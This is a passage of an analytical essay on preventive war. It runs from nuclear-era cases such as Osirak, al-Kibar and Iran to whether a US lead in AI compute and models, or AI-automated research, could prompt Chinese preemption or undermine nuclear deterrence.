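The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for the first few years. In 1946 the United States could not have destroyed Soviet industry, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. The explanation is much weaker by 1952, when the United States had 841 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps fifty, by a common later estimate.

The Soviet army in Europe made the expected harm from a war greater than Washington would accept, even while the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. If the United States had bombed Soviet cities, Soviet troops could have marched west and occupied the countries Washington was trying to protect. Western intelligence credited Moscow with 175 divisions. Later research showed that many of them had only a fraction of their troops, but American leaders based their decisions on the original estimate.

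Moral objections are harder to weigh, because they nearly always pointed the same way as the practical ones. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." NSC-68 treated such objections as sufficient on their own to rule out an attack. Yet the same government had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it planned to bomb seventy Soviet cities if war came. Its leaders evidently objected to starting such a war much more than to fighting one. Their scruples might have prevented an attack even if the practical case for one had been strong, but there is no way to tell, because the practical case was weak.

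Poor intelligence was another reason for delay. The Americans knew little about where the Soviet Union was building its bomb, so they could not have relied on a small raid to stop it. They also thought the bomb was further off than it was. Groves had thought the Soviets might need up to twenty years, and in July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

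Bas and Coe, who use the end of the monopoly as one of their cases, help explain why the estimated date mattered. In the example given earlier, a state that alone has a new weapon attacks only if its rival's chance of getting it exceeds about 14 per cent per period. If a period is a year, that corresponds to an average wait of about seven years. By that rule, a leader who believed Groves's estimate of twenty years would wait, and one who believed the CIA's estimate of four would attack. The monopoly had already ended by the time American estimates shortened that much.

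The end of the monopoly also weakened the United States less than many had feared. The United States kept a large lead in the number of weapons, and the Soviet Union needed years to build bombers and missiles that could reliably reach American cities. Power therefore shifted more slowly than the dates of the first tests suggest, which gave Washington time to rearm and to form the North Atlantic alliance.

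None of these explanations covers the whole period, but together they show that the United States had little opportunity to attack. In the 1940s it lacked the means to win quickly, and by the mid-1950s the Soviet Union could retaliate. The best moment for a preventive war was probably around 1952, and even then Western Europe would have suffered for it. Eisenhower doubted that a victory would be worth having. In 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a region from the Elbe to Vladivostok that had no government, communications or food.

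### China's bomb, 1963–64

In the early 1960s, China had no nuclear weapons and was much weaker than the Soviet Union. It had fought American troops in Korea and had quarrelled with Moscow, its only powerful ally. President John F. Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb so much that he considered using force to stop it. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the options included strikes with tactical nuclear weapons and raids by saboteurs from Taiwan.

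Kennedy also looked for Soviet help. In July 1963 he told his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow negotiating a nuclear test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. Kennedy was assassinated four months later, so nobody knows what he would have decided.

Under his successor, Lyndon Johnson, the State Department planner Robert Johnson studied the question and advised against an attack. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the military balance in Asia very little, because China would still be far weaker than the United States and would risk its own destruction by using a bomb. An attack could delay the programme by only a few years, and might miss important plants. In September 1964 the president's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see a Chinese test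 than an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

The worry about overlooking plants was justified. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce the plutonium. The bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, so an attack on Baotou could have begun a war with China without preventing the test.

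Kennedy and Robert Johnson, a planner, both expected China to have a bomb within a year or two, but they disagreed about how much power the United States would lose. Kennedy thought the bomb would be a catastrophe, while Johnson expected a nuisance. China's later behaviour supported Johnson's view, since it kept a small arsenal for decades and never used it.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

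By 1969 China had tested a hydrogen bomb, but it had few nuclear weapons and could hardly reach European Russia with them. In March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and dozens of Soviet soldiers died in the fighting that followed. Moscow reinforced the border and signalled that it might attack China's nuclear sites. On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react to such an attack. The Nixon administration made clear that it would oppose it.

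Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin met Chinese Premier Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October. China's leaders still feared an attack so much that most of them left Beijing that month and put their forces on alert.

Scholars disagree about whether Moscow meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. Fuhrmann counts the episode as one in which the Soviet Union seriously considered attacking. If Moscow was bluffing, the bluff worked, but it also dangerously led a nuclear-armed state to expect and prepare for an attack. Either way, the Soviet Union had good reasons to hold back. It could not be sure of destroying every Chinese bomb, and a war would have meant fighting a country of about 800 million people along a border thousands of kilometres long.

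### Iraq and Syria

Levy regards acquiring nuclear weapons as the clearest example of a threshold that can provoke an attack even when the overall balance of power changes only a little. States that have attacked for this reason have mainly targeted weaker opponents.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes only, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored it, but Israel attacked anyway because its prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make bombs.

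Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. Begin's government regarded the destruction of the reactor as a complete success. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has since argued that Osirak was poorly suited to making weapons material, and that the raid led Saddam to start a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. The United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear sites in the Gulf War of 1991 but missed some because it did not know about them. Inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme after the war.

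In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush refused because, although he thought the raid would be easy, he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning. Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it began operating.

Syria bulldozed the remains and did not retaliate. Israel kept silent about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to pretend that nothing important had happened. Few governments protested. As far as anyone knows, Syria never resumed the project, so the raid is the clearest success among the attacks on nuclear programmes. Conditions for an attack were unusually good, because the whole effort depended on one unfinished building and a foreign supplier.

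### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran had spread its nuclear programme over several sites, some of them deep underground, and had thousands of missiles it could use to retaliate. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, air defences, commanders and scientists. Nine days later American bombers struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan, using bombs that only the United States had. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American air base in Qatar. The fighting lasted twelve days and killed about a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel.

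The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years, although an early American intelligence assessment had put the delay at only a few months. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, but after the war the IAEA could no longer verify where it was. The attacks had destroyed much of Iran's equipment, but the attackers and everyone else now knew less about what remained.

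They did not regard the matter as settled. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran's leaders, missiles and navy as well as its nuclear sites, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and neighbouring Gulf states. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, on which much of the world's oil trade depends, almost stopped. Years earlier, Fuhrmann had named the closure of the strait as one of the consequences that attackers would have to consider. The warring parties agreed to a ceasefire in April.

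Unlike the attacks on Osirak and al-Kibar, the attack on Iran was followed by war, and a second war followed within a year. Russia and China condemned the attacks but did not fight for Iran, so neither war became a conflict between great powers.

### Fuhrmann and Kreps's data

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), the political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps (the Sarah Kreps who later wrote about the race towards AGI) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. They tested which features of the two states made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

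Past violence between the two states was among the strongest predictors of an attack. In the version published in 2010, Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate its coefficient at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because attacks are so rare, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. Other researchers reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same numbers, which rules out a calculation error but does not test whether the cases were well chosen.

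Fuhrmann and Kreps also found little sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they thought a particular country's bomb would be dangerous enough. Some individual cases seem to conflict with this finding. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials gave fear of condemnation as one reason for India's restraint. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear sites, and the defence secretary, William Perry, later said that it had been prepared to risk a war. But North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul, and Washington negotiated instead. The likely consequences of an attack evidently matter in particular crises, even if they do not explain much of the variation across all cases.

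The data include only targets without nuclear weapons, so the finding also does not account for nuclear retaliation. It is not evidence that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme regardless of the consequences.

Fuhrmann adds in his later survey that every country whose nuclear facilities were attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also built nuclear weapons or considered doing so. He suggests that dictators seem less predictable and therefore more threatening. Alliances may explain this pattern just as well. Britain and France were democracies when they built their bombs, but they were also American allies, and the United States had no reason to attack them.

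Many of the attacks also took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Allied commandos and bombers attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944, and Iran and Iraq each bombed the other's reactors during their war in the 1980s. Before 2025, states had rarely attacked nuclear sites in peacetime, and those attacks had not led to larger wars.

### How far the pattern reaches

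States have used force mostly against countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The partial exceptions are Iraq, which fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991 although Israel was widely believed to have the bomb, and Iran, which bombarded Israel in 2025 and 2026. In each case the fighting had already begun. No state has started a war to destroy another's nuclear arsenal.

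The Cuban missile crisis came closest to an exception between great powers. In October 1962 the Soviet Union was secretly placing missiles in Cuba that would have improved its ability to hit the United States. Kennedy's advisers spent some days discussing air strikes on the sites before they got a military estimate of how well strikes would work. RAND describes the estimate as sobering, since the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a secret bargain. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes from such episodes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought superiority would bring safety. That is a strong claim about what presidents believed, but it fits Kennedy's caution at a time when the United States had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

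Nuclear weapons do not explain all of this restraint. The Soviet Union had no bomb before 1949 and China had none before October 1964, so neither could have retaliated against an American attack with nuclear weapons. The United States held back both times because it expected heavy losses in a conventional war or doubted that an attack would work.

There are also very few great-power cases. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union and then China, and the Soviet Union considered attacking China, but none of these attacks took place. Even if leaders had a 40 per cent chance of attacking each time, there would be a better than one in five chance of no attack in all three cases (0.6³ = 0.216). The record therefore gives some reason to expect restraint, but it cannot show that the risk is small. The three cases also involved the same few governments, most of whose leaders had lived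 through a world war. In each case, leaders expected the bomb mainly to make their rival safer from attack. A rival's AI could be more alarming if leaders thought it would let that rival attack them without fear of retaliation.

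## How concentrated AI capability is and how it becomes military power

Unlike a bomb, which a government can use directly as a weapon, an AI lead consists of chips, models, researchers and armed forces that know how to use them. The United States is much further ahead in some of these than in others. Figures from late 2026 strongly support the premise that AI capability is concentrated among a few actors, at least for chips. They give weaker support to the premise that AI can shift military power quickly and by a large amount, because models spread within months and armed forces usually need years to make full use of them.

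### Chips, factories and researchers

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses customs records and company accounts to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. The table below adds Epoch AI's estimates of ownership and chip output, and a count of notable models from Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an American chip that began shipping in 2022.

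| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute by location, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
| Main chip designer's output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) |
| Notable AI models | 50 | 30 |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Epoch AI finds that their combined share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its ownership figure for China. Epoch AI thinks these make up roughly a third of China's compute, and counting them would raise China's share to about 7.5 per cent. Smuggling is hard to measure, and estimates run from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries' data centres, and neither figure for China includes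 those chips.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated, but outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California and pays other companies to make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes most of the chips in AI data centres.

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, relies increasingly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory. Even with ten times as much smuggled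 memory as China makes, Huawei would reach only about 11 per cent.

China does much better in talent. Caixin Global's summary credits it with 41 per cent of top AI papers, more than any other country, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a "deep bench" of Chinese AI engineers. But Chinese companies have less money to employ them. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

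No comparable public figure exists for military adoption. Both armed forces use AI, but neither publishes how many units rely on it or how well it works. Military adoption is therefore the most uncertain measure, even though it matters most for the balance of power.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In the spring of 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek put the gap at three to six months, according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations.

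In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of building web pages and other user interfaces. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treats this result as a turning point. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who concluded that China had caught up.

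Government tests of hacking, which matters more to military power than web design does, gave a different result. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs Chrome. The best American models turned about half of them into attacks that could take control of the program, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

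Percentages can make a gap in AI capability look smaller than it is. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3 per cent for the autumn. But if one model solves 95 per cent of the problems in a test and another solves 99.5 per cent, the weaker model fails ten times as often, even though the scores differ by less than five points. On harder problems, the same difference in ability could mean that one model succeeds half the time and the other nine times in ten.

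In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that gaps in months also depend on the method. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if the gap is counted from the January model, three months behind if it is counted from the June model, and five and a half months behind if American scores are assumed to have risen steadily between the two. Most published estimates fall between three and nine months, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and methods.

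The gap may now be growing. In November 2026 The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that new American rules on overseas data centres and American companies' efforts to stop rivals copying their models had delayed several Chinese releases. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major models to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the gap may be as much as nine months.

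All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April 2026, because it was so good at finding flaws in software. OpenAI was running experiments with its Astra models by July and still kept them in-house when it described them in early September, so its researchers had them at least seven weeks before the public. Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too. If American companies' unreleased models were three months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese companies' were one month ahead, an American lead of seven months in public models would be nine months with unreleased models included.

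### Private companies and the state

Private companies own most of this compute and built all the leading American models. A state whose companies lead in AI can turn that lead into military power only if it can get the technology from them. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone video with AI, after thousands of employees protested. American law lets the government make companies put defence orders first, but a company could challenge in court whether that covers handing over a model. The Chinese government has more control over its companies, though they have much less compute.

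Companies also sell to foreign customers. Until the US government tightened its rules, Chinese developers could rent advanced chips in third countries to train models, so America's main rival benefited from part of the world's American-designed computing power.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that the leading developers probably use less than half of all AI chips. In an emergency such as a war, a government could take over some of the remaining chips and use them to plan operations or search for flaws in enemy software. Chinese planners might therefore worry more about the computing capacity Washington could requisition within weeks than about the AI that American forces have today.

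### From a model to armed force

Suppose a company builds a model that can pick out warships in satellite images far better than any analyst. A navy has to take five steps before the model can help it win a battle.

1. Access: it needs a copy that it can run on its own secret networks, on terms the company accepts.
2. Integration: engineers have to connect the model to satellites, radars and command systems, and check that it does not mistake fishing boats for frigates.
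3. Production: finding twice as many targets helps little without more missiles to hit them.
4. Training: crews have to learn when to trust the model and when to overrule it.
5. Doctrine: commanders have to decide who may fire on the strength of its advice, and perhaps reorganise the fleet around it.

If access took three months and the other four steps then ran at the same time, with production the slowest at three years, the navy would need three years and three months. A rival eight months behind would have an equally good model long before then. The rival could still lose if it was slower at the other four steps, so the outcome would depend on its factories and officers as much as on its AI.

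The political scientist Michael Horowitz studies why armed forces differ in these later steps. Under his theory of adoption capacity, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy, which operated battleships better than any other navy, invented the carrier in 1918 but at first saw it as a way to spot targets for those battleships. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as floating airfields and overtook the British.

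Horowitz described two possible futures for military AI. If it grew out of commercial software, it would spread quickly and the first country to use it would gain little. If it needed secret military research or more computing power than most countries could afford, the leading countries would gain more. Both now seem partly true. The models are commercial and spread fast, so a smaller power can download a good one, but few countries have the computing power to run a million copies.

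The political scientist Jeffrey Ding puts even more weight on diffusion. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries gain lasting power from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the whole economy, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose furthest because it spread machine tools and standardised parts more widely. On this view, a lead of a few months in the best model matters little. Ding has also argued that China spreads new technology less well than its research output suggests, which would give the United States a larger advantage, but one that develops more slowly.

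A recent report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, extends this reasoning to AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to use the technology for valuable tasks at a cost that beats the alternatives. The report gives five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

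- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- control over the global information environment;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI pursues aims its makers did not intend;
- downstream political effects, which could include unrest over lost jobs.

Only the third works directly through weapons. The fourth and fifth could weaken the country that reached AGI first, so a rival might do better to wait and see whether that happened. Stokes also finds that AGI is a growing priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, so American progress towards it may alarm Beijing less.

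Cyberattacks are an important exception to the slow path from model to armed force. They need access and some integration but no missiles, and only small teams have to learn new methods. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a government could field new abilities in hacking, targeting or controlling drone swarms in "weeks, not years". It adds that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles and support cyber operations. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. Its estimate is plausible for hacking, but for swarms it applies only to a country that already has the drones.

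### When AI does AI research

Horowitz and Ding both assume that a follower has time to catch up. Anthropic disputes this, arguing that the company with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and that its models then help build the next ones. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies by 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis of DeepSeek V4 suggests that American companies' use of AI in research may already be widening the gap.

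Some of the best evidence on AI's part in research comes from OpenAI, which measures how often its coding agents finish tasks from its researchers. In October 2026 the agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

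These figures do not measure how much faster AI is improving. Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents and may keep the hardest for themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report behind the figures, also tracks lines of code and numbers of experiments, but doubling the number of experiments does not necessarily double the number of discoveries. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI wrote that high-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output, and that people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. The figures also do not measure how much Chinese companies gain from their own agents.

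By a rough calculation, such automation could nearly double a seven-month lead in a year. Suppose, generously, that agents did 46 per cent of all the leader's research instantly. The other 54 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go at most about 1.85 times as fast (1/0.54). A rival seven months behind would have agents like OpenAI's in March, which did 23 per cent, so its research would go about 1.3 times as fast (1/0.77). After a year at these speeds, a lead of seven months' progress at the old pace would grow to nearly fourteen.

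The rival would still reach each level of ability only a little over seven months after the leader. The lag in months, which is the usual measure of the gap, would hardly change while the real difference in ability nearly doubled. Chinese leaders who look only at the lag could therefore underestimate how far behind they are.

Automation also changes which resources matter. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of human labour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the organisation's heaviest users now spend $23,000 a day on agents. If companies can substitute compute for research labour, China's large supply of engineers will matter less and the United States' sevenfold advantage in compute will matter more. This is a stronger reason to expect a growing American lead than the success rates are.

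AI capability would jump abruptly only if agents took over the parts of research they now do worst and the supply of compute kept up. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, the estimates above will be too low, because humans would do almost none of the work that limits the speed of research.

### How long a lead lasts

A follower can also catch up by copying the leader's models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, would fit on a single large hard drive at one byte each, and so might a stolen American model of similar size. Brundage judges that AI companies cannot keep out skilled state hackers, which implies that a lead in models could disappear very quickly. CNAS, an American think tank, recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

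Distillation is slower but doesn't require a break-in. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations are doing this in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model.

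Distillation can copy only the abilities that show in a model's outputs. American companies train and filter their public models to refuse most requests for help with hacking, which may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyberattacks than at web design. A developer also cannot query a model that its rival keeps in-house. So distillation brings a follower close to the best public models but does little to help it catch up in the abilities that companies hold back, which include some of the most useful for war.

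Open-weight models spread fastest, because their makers publish the parameters for anyone to download, and no government can recall a model once it is public. These models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. On hacking tasks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

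A stolen or downloaded model still needs chips to run. If a task calls for a hundred thousand copies working at once, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute can run only a seventh as many, so the task would take it about seven times as long. A lead in compute could last into the 2030s, while a lead in models may last for months. An AI advantage would therefore last longest in work that uses a lot of compute, such as large cyber campaigns or automated research, and be weakest in tasks that one copy can do on a laptop or a drone.

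### Export controls, Taiwan and the oil embargo

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The controls slow China without force, much as Britain stayed ahead of Germany by building more ships. But they also make the shift in power more one-sided, which gives China more reason to fear the future.

Washington has not applied its chip export controls consistently. It decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which is better than any chip Huawei makes, in return for a quarter of the proceeds. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce itself in any year until at least 2028, and more than three times Huawei's expected output for 2026. Chinese customs officials at first blocked the chips, TIME reports, perhaps to protect Huawei's market or to gain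 leverage in negotiations.

American AI companies depend on chip factories in Taiwan, which China claims and which lies about 160 kilometres from its coast. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI would decide the balance of power, they could cut off most new chips by blockading or bombing Taiwan, without attacking American territory. China would lose less AI capacity than the United States, because American export controls already deny it most of TSMC's best chips. Tighter controls therefore reduce the AI capacity China would lose if the factories stopped.

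China's wider economy would suffer badly, however. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States, because its factories put chips into many other products. The United States would also keep the compute it already has. Capturing Taiwan's chip plants would help China little, because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and constant foreign maintenance. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since long before anyone made AI chips there, so the plants are unlikely to be its main reason for a war.

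Japan's position in 1941 resembles China's in some ways. In both cases the leading power controlled a vital supply, and the weaker country could forecast its own decline. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's total computing power grew at that rate and China could add no chips, China's share would fall from 10 per cent to 4 per cent in one year and below 2 per cent in two. Japan's navy expected its strength relative to the American fleet to fall more slowly than that.

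But Japan's ships would have stopped once its oil stocks ran out, while a Chinese data centre keeps working for years without new chips. Most of China's armed forces do not depend on such data centres. Japan could also hope to capture oil wells and use them, whereas China could not run captured chip plants. China makes some of its own chips, smuggles in others and can threaten to withhold rare earths, metals that American industry needs.

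Export controls have therefore not given China a deadline like the one Japan faced. They would come closer if the United States cut off China's access to overseas data centres and smuggling routes just as both countries' armed forces came to depend on large-scale AI. The rules that delayed Chinese models in November 2026 are a step in that direction.

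## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence

China's leaders would have far more reason to fear an American lead in AI if that lead could neutralise their nuclear weapons. As long as China can retaliate against an attack by destroying American cities, it can fall behind in AI and still be fairly safe from conquest.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a small lead might grow into one. The first group to automate AI research would improve its models faster and faster. Its country could then interfere with rivals' AI programmes and build an economic, industrial and eventually military lead.

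A nuclear-armed rival could still resist if it had a *secure second strike*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with unacceptable damage, whatever the attacker does first. To overcome that, the leading state would need a disarming first strike, destroying or disabling the rival's nuclear forces before they can fire, a near-perfect defence against them, or a combination of the two. If the rival had 500 warheads, a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of them, and missile defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, two or three would still get through (500 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.5), and few gains would be worth the loss of two or three cities.

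### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

*The Free World Must Prevail*, part of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, makes the boldest case that an AI lead could defeat nuclear deterrence. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a lead of two or three years in AI would amount to a lead of 20 or 30 years in weapons. An American-led coalition had roughly that advantage over Iraq in 1991, and it defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred hours of ground fighting, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

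Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows only what a technological lead can do to a conventional army. But Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat nuclear forces too. He argues that better sensors and analysis would find even the quietest submarines and the trucks from which Russia and China can launch missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He considers economic growth of tens of per cent a year plausible. If one economy grew by 30 per cent a year and another of the same size by 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large after a decade. He thinks even a lead of a few months might be enough if an early superintelligence could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking.

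*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes similar weapons but presents them as possibilities. A "transparent ocean" would reveal where submarines are, AI might pinpoint mobile launchers, and an anti-missile system might stop whatever survived. The paper calls the result a "strategic monopoly" on power. It distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's infrastructure.

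Nuclear forces also stay in service for a long time, which could be a problem if science speeds up. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, presents a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast by 2030. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines and expects to use them for decades. In the thought experiment, before the last submarine first went to sea, detection science would already be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired. Researchers are using AI to look for better superconductors, which could make detectors of steel hulls more practical, but they have no confirmed breakthrough.

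*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in more detail what a disarming strike would require. The attacker would have to stop the victim from launching its missiles on warning of an attack, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and underground silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome the moral taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these tasks are physically possible but have been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by doing most of the engineering and administration. The leading state could then afford satellites that detect submarines by radar and laser, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

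The figures in the article do not fully support this. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, production takes 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and research and administration take the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Production would also have to become at least two thirds cheaper for total costs to fall tenfold. Pimpale thinks production costs can fall a long way, because the price of many components is mostly engineering and testing. But in his example of missile defence, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops $1 million. A tenfold saving would only make the two costs equal, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

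### Fearon's reply

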